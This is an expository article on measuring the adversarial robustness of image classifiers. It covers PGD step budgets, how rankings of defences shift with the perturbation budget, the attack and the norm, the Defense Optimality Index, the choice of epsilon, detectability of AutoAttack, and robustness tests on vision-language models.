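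### Early successes and endless cycles

The evidence for short attacks is stronger for defended models at standard budgets. Doldo and colleagues ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on 12 models from RobustBench, with step size α = ε/4. When PGD succeeded, it needed a median of two or three steps. The highest mean for any model was 7.96 steps, so at most 8% of the successful attacks on that model took 100 steps or more.

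This is consistent with the results for ViT-B/16. Huang and colleagues chose a budget small enough for many images to survive a short attack on undefended encoders, so the nearest errors for many of those images were probably close to the edge of the threat set, where PGD is most likely to miss them. At 4/255, Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three steps to fool an ordinary ResNet-50.

Most of the computation goes to images on which PGD never fools the model, because it uses all 1,000 steps on them. Cycle detection can cut these runs short because, with a fixed step size and no momentum, each point depends only on the point before it. If the attack returns to an earlier point, it will repeat the same steps forever. It has already tested every point on this loop without finding an error, so it can stop.

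In the one-feature model with the misleading slope, PGD returns to an earlier point on its fourth step, and cycle detection stops it there. For real images, the program stores a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation and compares each new fingerprint with the stored ones. The proof doesn't cover models that give random outputs or Auto-PGD, whose next step also depends on its previous move and current step size.

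The saving from cycle detection varied greatly between models. On a CIFAR-10 network it saved 96%, cutting the total from about 5.97 million steps to 216,000. On the five ImageNet models it saved between 42% and 92%. On two CIFAR-100 models it saved less than 2%, because PGD kept reaching new points until the step limit on most of the images that the model still classified correctly. Doldo and colleagues note that some images need thousands of steps before the model misclassifies them, and these images can't be identified with certainty from a short run.

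Once an attack run enters a cycle, it will never succeed, but a run from another starting point might, so the remaining steps can be used for a new random start. With 500 steps per image on seven CIFAR models, such restarts lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 points. On the MNIST network with logit squeezing, 10,000 starts lowered accuracy by 34 points. Restarts seem to make little difference for most adversarially trained models but a large difference for defences that distort the loss surface.

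### Testing with limited computation

An evaluator who doesn't have enough compute to run long attacks on every image should usually reduce the number of images before reducing the number of steps. Attacking 1,000 random images for 100 steps takes as many gradient computations as attacking 10,000 images for ten. The smaller sample adds an error of about three points in either direction, and the evaluator can calculate its likely size. Stopping too early always makes the model look better by an unknown amount, which was more than 50 points for ViT-B/16.

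The attack should also stop on each image as soon as it succeeds. Since most successes come within a few steps, a ten-step run on all the images removes the easy ones, and only the survivors, or a random sample of them, need the longer attack. Suppose 600 of 1,000 images survive ten steps, and a 1,000-step attack succeeds on 30 of 100 randomly chosen survivors. The estimated accuracy under the long attack is 60% × 0.7 = 42%, with a sampling margin of about five points. Testing the sample takes at most 100,000 further steps, instead of 600,000 for all the survivors.

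An evaluator who mainly wants to find failures can instead choose survivors by their coordinates. Huang and colleagues scored each survivor by its drift minus its remaining margin, ρ − m. When they randomly paired an image that failed by 200 steps with one that didn't, the image that failed had the higher score 82% of the time. Images chosen this way aren't a random sample, so their failure rate doesn't apply to the other survivors.

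A test of a new defence should use part of its computation to attack a few dozen images from hundreds of starts each. If new errors keep appearing on those images as starts are added, a test with one or five starts has probably overestimated the model's accuracy.

When there are many models to screen, drift can help decide which ones to test further. Of the 42 encoders, 17 lost at least 20 points between 10 and 200 steps. If an evaluator could run the long attack on only 11 encoders, choosing those with the highest drift would find 11 of the 17. Choosing those with the highest survival would find five, about as many as choosing at random. The other encoders would still have only their ten-step results, which are loose upper bounds.

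## How the ranking of defences changes with budget and attack

Suppose two defences have straight-line robustness curves. Defence A has 88% clean accuracy and loses 5 percentage points for every 1/255 added to the budget. Defence B has 70% clean accuracy but loses 2.5 points per 1/255.

| Budget ε | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 68% | 60% |
| 8/255 | 48% | 50% |
| 16/255 | 8% | 30% |

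The developers of A and B can each truthfully call their own defence the more robust of the two, A's at 4/255 and B's at 8/255, because the curves cross at 7.2/255. A perfect attack would confirm both claims, since they concern different threat sets.

Rankings can also change at a single ε when the attack changes, as Huang and colleagues found when they ran PGD for longer. In that case, at least one of the measured accuracies is a loose upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

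### Reversals in an early benchmark

In 2019, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* found both kinds of reversal. The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 defences it tested. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's outputs on clean and attacked images. ADP averages three networks trained to make diverse predictions, Convex is a certified defence, and RSE adds random noise inside the network. NES is an attack that estimates gradients from the model's output probabilities. All the attacks used a budget of 8/255.

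| Defence | Clean accuracy | FGSM | Basic iterative | NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 66.7% |
| PGD training | 87.3% | 56.0% | 48.3% | 65.5% |
| Convex | 66.3% | 36.6% | 34.3% | 44.0% |
| RSE | 86.1% | 29.0% | 23.5% | 79.7% |
| ADP | 94.1% | 56.0% | 12.2% | 12.1% |

ADP and PGD training tie under FGSM, but PGD training is 36 points ahead under the basic iterative method. RSE ranks first under NES and fourth under the basic iterative method, probably because its random outputs make NES's gradient estimates inaccurate.

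A reader can easily resolve these reversals by taking the lowest figure for each defence. Over all 11 attacks in the comparison, these are 55.8% for TRADES, 48.3% for PGD training, 32.9% for Convex, 23.5% for RSE and 2.4% for ADP. The tie between ADP and PGD training came from using FGSM.

The ranking of TRADES and PGD training also changes with the budget. Both networks use the same architecture and a training budget of about 8/255. PGD training has the higher clean accuracy, but TRADES leads at 8/255 and at ε = 0.05 (12.75/255). PGD training leads again at 0.15 (38.25/255). Their measured curves therefore cross at least twice, so taking the lowest figure at each budget would still not produce a single ranking.

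*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues), the published version of the study, lists such changes in ranking as its first finding and recommends reporting whole curves. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), a follow-up with 55 ImageNet models, keeps the curves and adds similar ones for noise, blur and other image corruptions, plotted against severity instead of ε.

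### Crossings inside the usual range

Curves can also cross at budgets of 8/255 or less, which matters to someone who only tests at 8/255 and may not worry about a crossing between 13/255 and 38/255. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) compared classifiers at 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255, all values that researchers commonly use, and found that some of the curves crossed within that range. Of the 22 conference papers they surveyed, 12 gave results for only one threshold, so their readers could not have noticed a crossing.

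Risse and colleagues also prove that two curves can cross any number of times. Four images are enough for three reversals, for example when the smallest successful perturbations are 1, 4, 5 and 8 for one model and 2, 3, 6 and 7 for another, in units of 1/255.

| Budget ε | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5/255 | 75% | 100% |
| 3.5/255 | 75% | 50% |
| 5.5/255 | 25% | 50% |
| 7.5/255 | 25% | 0% |

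Testing at two or three budgets therefore can't rule out that the ranking reverses between them, although curves measured on thousands of images are usually much smoother than these.

One common reason the ranking changes with the test budget is that the networks were trained at different budgets. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) trained networks at budgets up to 12/255, all with clean accuracies around 85%, and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD. At each of the four test budgets plotted, the network with the lowest error had been trained somewhat above the test budget, and error rose again for networks trained at still larger budgets. The paper predicts that the largest training budget will give the lowest error only when the test budget is very large.

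It therefore advises developers to train with a larger perturbation budget than the one they want to defend against. On a leaderboard with a fixed ε, like the one run by Croce and colleagues, a developer could move up the ranking this way without a better training method.

### Building an attack for the whole curve

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues made the most thorough recent attempt to replace single-budget rankings. They tested 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, on 1,000 images each. Besides ℓ2 and ℓ∞, they used ℓ1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, and ℓ0, which counts how many features change.

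Their method starts from a pool of minimum-norm attacks. The attack frontier is the best known curve from AttackBench, built from the smallest distance that any attack in the pool has found for each image. Running the entire pool on every new model would take too many queries, so Scionis and colleagues looked for a small combination of attacks that comes close to the frontier. Each attack can have between 100 and 1,000 queries. A greedy algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly makes the change with the largest gain per added query,

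$$g_{a,\hat q} = \frac{\overline{\mathrm{AOI}}(q') - \overline{\mathrm{AOI}}(q)}{\hat q - q_a},$$

where $q$ is the current allocation of queries, $q'$ is the allocation after raising attack $a$ from $q_a$ to $\hat q$ queries, and $\overline{\mathrm{AOI}}$ is the average Attack Optimality Index over 17 of the models. If 100 queries for one attack would raise the average by 0.6 points and 500 for another would raise it by 1.5, the algorithm picks the first, which gains twice as much per query.

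This gives three combinations of attacks for each norm, with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger combination contains the smaller one, so a tester can start with 4,000 queries and continue if the result is unclear. Under ℓ∞, the smallest combination uses 800 queries for the fast minimum-norm attack described earlier and 3,200 for a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD, more than half of them for restarts.

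Scionis and colleagues compared these combinations with AutoAttack on the 13 models they had not used to build them. They ran AutoAttack at ten budgets per model and drew straight lines between the results to get a curve. The table shows how often the 12,000-query combinations did at least as well as AutoAttack.

| Norm | Over the whole curve | At the standard ε | Mean accuracy at the standard ε, relative to AutoAttack |
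|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

On one ImageNet model under ℓ2, the new attacks did much better than AutoAttack, lowering accuracy to 15.5% instead of 20.3%. Under ℓ∞, the norm that most leaderboards and defences use, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger at the standard budget. It left another ImageNet model with 32.2% accuracy after about 3,200 queries per image, while the new combination left 33.1% after 12,000. Over the whole ℓ∞ curve, the new attacks have a small advantage, with an average index of 99.6% against 99.2%, but some of it may come from interpolating linearly between AutoAttack's ten budgets.

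All the attacks in the pool use the model's gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that their method doesn't faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack for such defences.

### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank defences, Scionis and colleagues define a defence frontier. For each image, it takes the largest distance among all the models $f$ in a set $\mathcal{M}$, as measured by the attack combination $\mathcal{E}$:

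$$d^\star_{\mathrm{def}}(x) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}} d_{\mathcal{E}}(x; f).$$

This describes an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real model for that image. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) compares the area under a model's robustness curve with the area under the frontier's:

$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\mathrm{AUREC}_{\mathcal{E}}(f)}{\mathrm{AUREC}^\star_{\mathrm{def}}}.$$

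Both areas run up to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. By then every model in the set has failed on every image, so the area under a model's curve is simply its mean distance. The index is therefore

$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\sum_i d_i(f)}{\sum_i \max_{g \in \mathcal{M}} d_i(g)}.$$

Adding a third model to the two five-image models compared earlier shows how an extra model affects the ranking. Distances are in units of 1/255, and the images are in the same order for each model.

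| Model | Distances | Mean | DOI with two models | DOI with three models | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 3, 7, 12, 20 | 8.4 | 91% | 75% | 40% |
| Second | 0, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 6.6 | 72% | 59% | 40% |
| Third | 0, 2, 2, 2, 30 | 7.2 | – | 64% | 20% |

Adding the third model raises the frontier and lowers the other two scores by the same factor, so the set of models affects the scores but not the order of the models already in it. Scores from different sets aren't comparable, which is why Scionis and colleagues fixed and released their reference set. A later defence that beats the frontier on enough images could score above 100%.

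The range of ε matters more. The third model's accuracy is far lower than the second's at most budgets between 2/255 and 9/255, but it ranks higher because it is extremely resistant on one image. If the areas stopped at 8/255, the order would be second, first, third. The DOI doesn't require the tester to choose an ε, but like the other areas it weights all budgets equally, here up to the budget at which the last image is misclassified.

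The 2019 paper *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* had already proposed a measure that doesn't require choosing ε, the Accuracy-Robustness Area. It is the area between a model's curve of accuracy against budget and the accuracy of a naive classifier. For a straight curve, it is about $\tfrac{1}{2}S(A - N)$, where $A$ is clean accuracy, $N$ is the naive classifier's accuracy and $S$ is the budget at which the model does no better than the naive classifier. With $N$ = 10%, defence A from the start of this section scores 6.1/255 and defence B scores 7.2/255. The measure doesn't depend on other models, but B's higher score still comes from budgets above 7.2/255.

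### How far the rankings moved

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at each of ten budgets. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences shifted in rank by at least five places over the range of budgets. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models shifted by at least two places.

These counts don't show how large the differences in accuracy were. Where most models have close to zero accuracy, for example, a handful of images can move a model several places. Comparing the ranking at the standard ε with the DOI ranking gives a better idea of how much a leaderboard would change. These are some of the models that moved most, together with the ℓ2 leader, using Scionis and colleagues' labels (C for CIFAR-10 and I for ImageNet).

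| Model | Trained against | Tested under | Accuracy at the standard ε | Rank there | DOI | Rank by DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C8 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9% | 3 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | 58.9% | 16 | 60.4% | 7 |
| C19 | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | 71.1% | 4 | 59.5% | 8 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 77.1% | 1 | 82.0% | 1 |
| C6 | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | 66.5% | 3 | 87.7% | 1 |
| I3 | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | 53.9% | 1 | 75.0% | 4 |

Only C8 and C9 moved more than four places under ℓ2, and neither had been trained against ℓ2 alone. Among the four models trained against ℓ2 alone, only the second and third swapped places, and their accuracies at the standard ε differed by one image in 1,000. Under ℓ∞, no CIFAR-10 model moved more than two places. The standard ranking was therefore fairly stable for models tested under the norm they were trained for.

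First place changed in both ℓ∞ rankings. C6 is 1.3 points behind the two leading CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, and I3 is 0.1 points ahead of I9 at 4/255. With 1,000 test images, neither gap is large enough to establish an order, so the curves mostly separated models that the standard test had left nearly tied. The separation can be considerable. I9's DOI is 83.9%, so I3's mean distance is about 11% shorter than I9's.

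A few reversals involve much larger gaps. Under ℓ2, C19 beats C9 by 12.2 points at the standard ε of 0.5, but C9 overtakes it at larger budgets. Their DOIs are almost equal, so C9's lead after the crossing adds up to about as much as C19's lead before it. Under ℓ∞, I3 beats I1 by 8.7 points at 4/255 but falls behind at larger budgets, and their DOIs are again within a point of each other.

Scionis and colleagues report this as the only ℓ∞ pair they observed whose order reverses beyond the standard budget. There may be others, because in their results C4 beats C6 at 8/255 but has a lower DOI, which is possible only if C6's curve is higher at some other budget.

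### The choice of norm

Changing the norm can reverse which of two models is more robust, even when both are linear. Suppose one model uses a single feature with weight 1 and gives an input a score of 0.2, while another uses four features, each with weight 1, and gives it a score of 0.6. The first model is more robust under ℓ∞, where the distances to the decision boundary are 0.2 and 0.6/4 = 0.15, but the second is more robust under ℓ2, where they are 0.2 and 0.6/2 = 0.3.

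Risse and colleagues found that comparisons between trained networks depend on the norm too. The DOI rankings of the 20 CIFAR-10 models show how large the effect can be:

| Model | Trained against | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

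These shifts are much larger than those between the standard ε and the DOI under ℓ∞. A curve over every ε in one norm can therefore miss shifts that a single test in a second norm would reveal. Three of the ImageNet models, however, rank in the top four under all four norms.

*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) found a similar trade-off with elastic attacks, which warp an image slightly. Training networks against elastic attacks with larger budgets generally improved accuracy against strong elastic attacks but lowered it against every other attack in the study.

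### Whether distant reversals matter

A reversal in the ranking matters little to a defender if it occurs at a budget that no attacker will use. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021), which compares training methods at budgets from 2/255 to 8/255, similarly calls robustness to extremely small perturbations "arguably less interesting" for security.

Some reversals at small budgets are trivial. An undefended network in Dong and colleagues' benchmark had 92.6% clean accuracy, more than either adversarially trained network, and 0% under the basic iterative method at 8/255. Its accuracy curve must therefore cross theirs, but that doesn't make it a good defence. Even so, a budget as small as 2/255 can matter. Convex was designed for that budget, so ranking it at 8/255 means testing it at four times the intended perturbation size.

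The argument is stronger above the standard budget. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) found that small networks trained with weight decay overtook a larger, adversarially trained one only above ε = 40 (apparently on the 0–255 scale), which is five times the CIFAR-10 standard. PGD training overtakes TRADES somewhere between 1.6 and 4.8 times the standard. The upper end of that range, ε = 0.15 on the 0–1 scale, is at least four times the median distance for either network under the basic iterative method, so few images probably survive there and the gap between the networks is likely to be small.

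Reversals at large budgets are also harder to trust because attacks can miss more errors there, as PGD did in the exact tests on MNIST networks. If an attack misses more errors on one model than on another, their measured curves can cross even if their true curves don't. The comparison of TRADES and PGD training used 20 steps from a single start, so a stronger attack might move or remove the second crossing.

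The argument doesn't apply to the crossings that Risse and colleagues found between 1/255 and 8/255. It is also little help to anyone choosing between C9 and C19 without a firm upper limit on the attacker's budget, because each model leads substantially over part of the range.

If one defence's curve lies above another's at every ε, the choice of ε can't change their order. Scionis and colleagues use this to save computation. Under ℓ∞, C9's curve after 4,000 queries was already below C6's curve after 12,000 at every ε. More queries could only lower C9's curve further, so they could reject C9 after a third of the usual number of queries.

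That settles the comparison under their attacks, but C6's curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it below C9's. One model is provably more robust than another at a given ε only if its certified accuracy is higher than the other's accuracy under attack.

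## How to choose the size of the budget

When two robustness curves cross, picking a winner requires deciding which budgets matter. Ideally, the budget ε would be large enough to cover every change that a model should ignore and small enough to exclude every change that makes a different answer correct. The usual values come from much looser reasoning.

### Where the customary values came from

Goodfellow and colleagues started from the precision of the data, because a classifier should not react to changes smaller than one colour level. Their ImageNet example used ε = 0.007, the size of one level after the network had converted the image to real numbers. For MNIST they used a much larger ε of 0.25, because each pixel is essentially either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the altered digits easily. For CIFAR-10 they used 0.1, but on preprocessed images whose values had a standard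 deviation of about 0.5, so 0.1 isn't comparable with 8/255.

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues trained and tested with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and both values became customary. They wrote that the set of allowed perturbations should capture how similar two images look, and that better measures of similarity than ℓ∞ were an important subject for future research. They did not derive either budget from visual similarity. In 2020 Risse and colleagues wrote that they knew of no stated reasons for the customary thresholds.

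A budget of 0.3 on MNIST is less extreme than it sounds. On a purely black-and-white digit, an attacker can raise a 0 to at most 0.3 or lower a 1 to as low as 0.7, so rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before classification would undo the attack, as it would any ℓ∞ attack below 0.5. Rounding would destroy most of the information in a colour photograph, which helps explain why the MNIST budget can be almost ten times the CIFAR-10 budget.

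For ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues limited most of their experiments to 16/255. Changes of that size already caused many errors, and people see them as slight noise, if they notice them at all. The origin of today's usual budget, 4/255, is less clear. Researchers may have chosen it partly because larger changes are harder to defend against. The network trained with adversarial logit pairing kept almost no accuracy at 16/255 under a long attack, while the best ImageNet model in Scionis and colleagues' tests kept more than half at 4/255.

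### Limits at both ends

Near ε = 0, every defence looks good, and an undefended model often looks best. The smallest useful ε depends on what the attacker can submit. Pintor and colleagues fooled ordinary ImageNet networks on about half of the images with changes of a tenth of one colour level, but saving the results as 8-bit images would round those changes away. If ε is below 1/255, the original is the only 8-bit image in the threat set.

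At the other end, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey once ε reaches 0.5, which limits robust accuracy to 10% on CIFAR-10 because its ten classes are equally large. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7.

The same reasoning gives a lower limit for particular pairs of images. If two images of different classes are a distance $D$ apart, the point halfway between them belongs to both threat sets as soon as ε reaches $D/2$, and the model must be wrong about at least one of them. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between classes in several datasets, with all features scaled to run from 0 to 1:

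| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Conflict begins at ε |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.135 (34/255) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.27 | 0.135 (34/255) |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.035 (9/255) |
| Smartphone motion data | 0.26 | 0.13 |

A budget of 8/255 is about a quarter of the limit for CIFAR-10 but almost at the limit for traffic signs, so copying a value from one dataset to another can change what a model must do to pass the test. Each limit is based on the closest pair of images with different labels in a sample, so a larger sample could give a lower limit. A budget just above the limit creates a conflict between labels for very few images.

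### When the true class changes

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that ε = 0.4 is not safe for MNIST, although it looks safe by this measure. They searched for invariance-based adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that people would now label differently although the model's answer stays the same. An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's answer but not the correct one.

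Their program took a digit, searched for the image of another class that came closest to it after small rotations and shifts, and used that image to alter the digit within the budget. One of the researchers also changed 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. The table shows how often at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

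| How the digits were altered | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| By program | 21% | 37% |
| By hand | 26% | 88% |

They showed the same digits to a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered at that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the one people gave only 63% of the time. On the hand-made digits, it matched 12% of the time. The certificate's guarantee that the network's answer won't change is mathematically correct, but it is a mistake to assume that the correct answer stays the same for every change within the budget.

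Training at a large ε can make this problem worse. On digits that people labelled differently after a perturbation at ε = 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, and a network trained with PGD at 0.3 never did. These percentages are rough because few digits changed label at that budget. But across networks trained at budgets from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people fell as the training budget rose, and even training below 0.1 reduced it somewhat. The advice to train at a larger ε than the one to defend against therefore has a drawback that a leaderboard doesn't measure.

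A network can still score well on such a test because datasets contain shortcuts. In a simplified version of Tramèr and colleagues' theoretical example, one feature is +0.5 or −0.5 and defines the true class. A second feature is +1 or −1 and matches the class in 95% of the data. A model that uses only the second feature has 95% robust accuracy at ε = 0.9, because no allowed change can reverse that feature's sign. A change of 0.6 to the first feature can change the true class, but the model's prediction stays the same. On MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be such a shortcut, since it predicts the digit 8 fairly well and still does so under perturbations of 0.4.

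Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images made networks agree with people more often, but networks trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

The evidence for colour images is thinner. Tramèr and colleagues cite one study in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and another that used 32/255 to turn images of one class gradually into another. Some defences have aimed for robustness at 32/255. The standard 8/255 is well below both values, but the second crossing between TRADES and PGD training is somewhere between 13/255 and 38/255, so it may not be. Scores that use the area under a curve, such as the Defense Optimality Index, have the same problem, because part of a model's area may come from answers that are no longer correct.

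### Perception and class distances as grounds

Most researchers who justify an ε appeal to human perception, but how a change looks depends on its pattern as well as its size. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch altered in two ways. One version replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise that a viewer can't see. Both changes have an ℓ2 length of 19. If ε is 19 or more, a robust model has to ignore the pineapple, and if ε is smaller, the test allows the model to react to the invisible noise. Tramèr and colleagues also cite a perturbation of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, although Kurakin and colleagues considered changes of that size slight noise.

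A better distance measure could help but can't fully solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance that always agrees with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because a program with such a distance could give each image the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

Distances between classes are easier to calculate, but they depend on which images are in the dataset. MNIST contains centred, straightened digits, so the nearest 3 to a given 8 may differ from it mainly in position or slant. A person with an image editor can make a much closer 3, which is why a budget of 0.4 failed in the human test despite being below the calculated limit of 0.44. A budget above the calculated limit is too large, but one below it may be too large as well.

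### What a real attacker can do

A security team may struggle to base ε on its attackers, because few attackers face a limit of this kind. An attacker who can upload any image, for example, can change it by more than 8/255. One who has to print a picture and hold it up to a camera can't control individual pixels, although Kurakin and colleagues found that many of their altered images still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed.

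Like Croce and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues defend ℓp budgets as a minimum test. They argue that a model that fails it will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. This is a good reason to test at a small ε, but it doesn't help in choosing among larger values. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that companies now need risk estimates to satisfy regulators, and that testing at only one budget can be misleading.

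### Whether standard perturbations are too easy to detect

A real attacker may also want to avoid detection. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong because a simple program can recognise its images. Their detector breaks an image into wave patterns of different frequencies and measures the strength of each. A random forest then learns to tell clean images from attacked ones using these measurements. A second version does the same with the network's feature maps, which are its intermediate outputs.

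They attacked an undefended WideResNet-28-10. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Attack | Success on the network | Missed by the image detector | Missed by the feature-map detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.1% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD | 99.3% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0% | 0.3% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.3% | 47.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 42.7% | 40.7% |

The detectors also raised false alarms. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the reported F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms, imply that the image detector flagged about 8% of clean CIFAR-10 images in the AutoAttack test. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, it missed 11% of the AutoAttack images and flagged about a third of the clean ones. The feature-map detector made almost no errors in the same test. Detection of AutoAttack generally improved at higher resolutions,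 while DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner remained hard to detect.

DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner search for the smallest change that fools the network, which is usually tiny if the network is undefended. AutoAttack can use the full 8/255 even where a much smaller change would work. Much of the contrast between these attacks may therefore come from perturbation size, although Lorenz and colleagues report that AutoAttack still did worse at its best ε. Most networks on RobustBench have defences that make such tiny changes less effective. Pintor and colleagues found a median distance of about 8/255 for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, so an attacker can't rely on much smaller changes to fool that network on most images.

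None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector, either. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who don't know about a defence, and a detector is a defence. A fair test would use an attack that searches for images that fool both the classifier and the detector. Until someone runs that test, the high detection rates are little evidence of how well the detector would work against an attacker who knows about it.

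A perturbation can also be easy for a program to detect without being visible to a person. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021), a companion paper, finds no obvious clue in the pixels, only in the frequencies. The criticism has had little effect on practice. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) mentions it but still treats a top RobustBench rank as compelling evidence, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the benchmark's standard tool.

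### A budget that separates models

A benchmark is of little use if every model scores close to zero. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of image classifiers, used FGSM and PGD together instead of AutoAttack, because AutoAttack left nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. Lowering ε would have been a better solution, because AutoAttack at a smaller budget could also have separated the models and would probably have given tighter upper bounds on robust accuracy.

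Users can't tell from a budget that spreads the scores out whether the differences matter to them. The budget also has to change as models improve, and then old and new scores are no longer comparable. CIFAR-10 hasn't needed such a change yet. The leading accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 66.56% in June 2021 and 73.71% for the top-ranked network in April 2026, so better models can still score higher.

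### Records instead of images

The columns in a table of data rarely share a unit the way pixels share colour levels, so researchers often measure ε in standard deviations, as in the census and cybersecurity tests. If the standard deviation is 14 years for age and 12 hours for weekly working time, an attacker with ε = 0.3 may change a person's age by up to 4.2 years and their working time by up to 3.6 hours. There is no reason to expect these two changes to be equally hard to make or to notice. Adding more pensioners to the dataset would also change the standard deviation of age, and therefore the threat set for the same person.

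The problem is worse for skewed features. Suppose most network connections transfer a few thousand bytes, but a few very large ones raise the standard deviation to a million. A budget of ε = 0.3 standard deviations then lets an attacker add or subtract up to 300,000 bytes, which is many times the size of a typical connection and can make the total negative.

For a yes-or-no feature that equals 1 in a share $p$ of records, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so switching it from 0 to 1 requires a budget of

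$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \ge 2 .$$

If a feature can only be 0 or 1, an ℓ∞ attacker with ε below 1 can't flip it, but may set it to values in between that no real record can have. Carlini and colleagues suggest ℓ0 budgets for such data.

Features can also depend on one another. If a record lists the number of packets, their average size and the total bytes, changing each separately usually makes the record describe a connection that can't exist. Rajhans and Khawarev, in their cybersecurity study, and Alevcan and colleagues, in their malware study, both altered features directly.

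The threat set in such tests can include impossible records and also exclude large changes that leave a malicious program working. For malware, Carlini and colleagues say that the altered program has to keep its harmful behaviour, and that the size of the change may not matter. A tester could therefore list the edits an attacker can make and check that each altered file still runs.

### Vision-language models

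For models that answer questions about images, ε still has its usual meaning for the picture, but accuracy is harder to interpret. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, compared LLaVA-1.5-13B with Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision on 500 questions. They ran PGD at six ℓ∞ budgets from 2/255 to 255/255. The settings grew with the budget, from five steps of 0.00196 to 30 steps of 0.06274, so the attack could travel at least the full ε at both ends of the range. These are their results at five of the budgets:

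| Budget ε | LLaVA accuracy | LLaVA drop (points) | Llama accuracy | Llama drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 7.0 | 36.2% | 6.6 |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 8.4 | 33.0% | 9.8 |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 10.6 | 36.2% | 6.6 |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 20.0 | 37.4% | 5.4 |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 36.0 | 31.4% | 10.2 |

Whether Llama or LLaVA is more robust depends on both ε and the measure. Fox and colleagues judge robustness by the drop in accuracy and call Llama more robust, particularly at large budgets. At 8/255, LLaVA has the smaller drop, although with 500 questions the difference could be due to chance. As a share of clean accuracy, LLaVA loses less at every budget in the table up to 16/255 and more at the two largest. Its absolute accuracy is higher than Llama's in every row.

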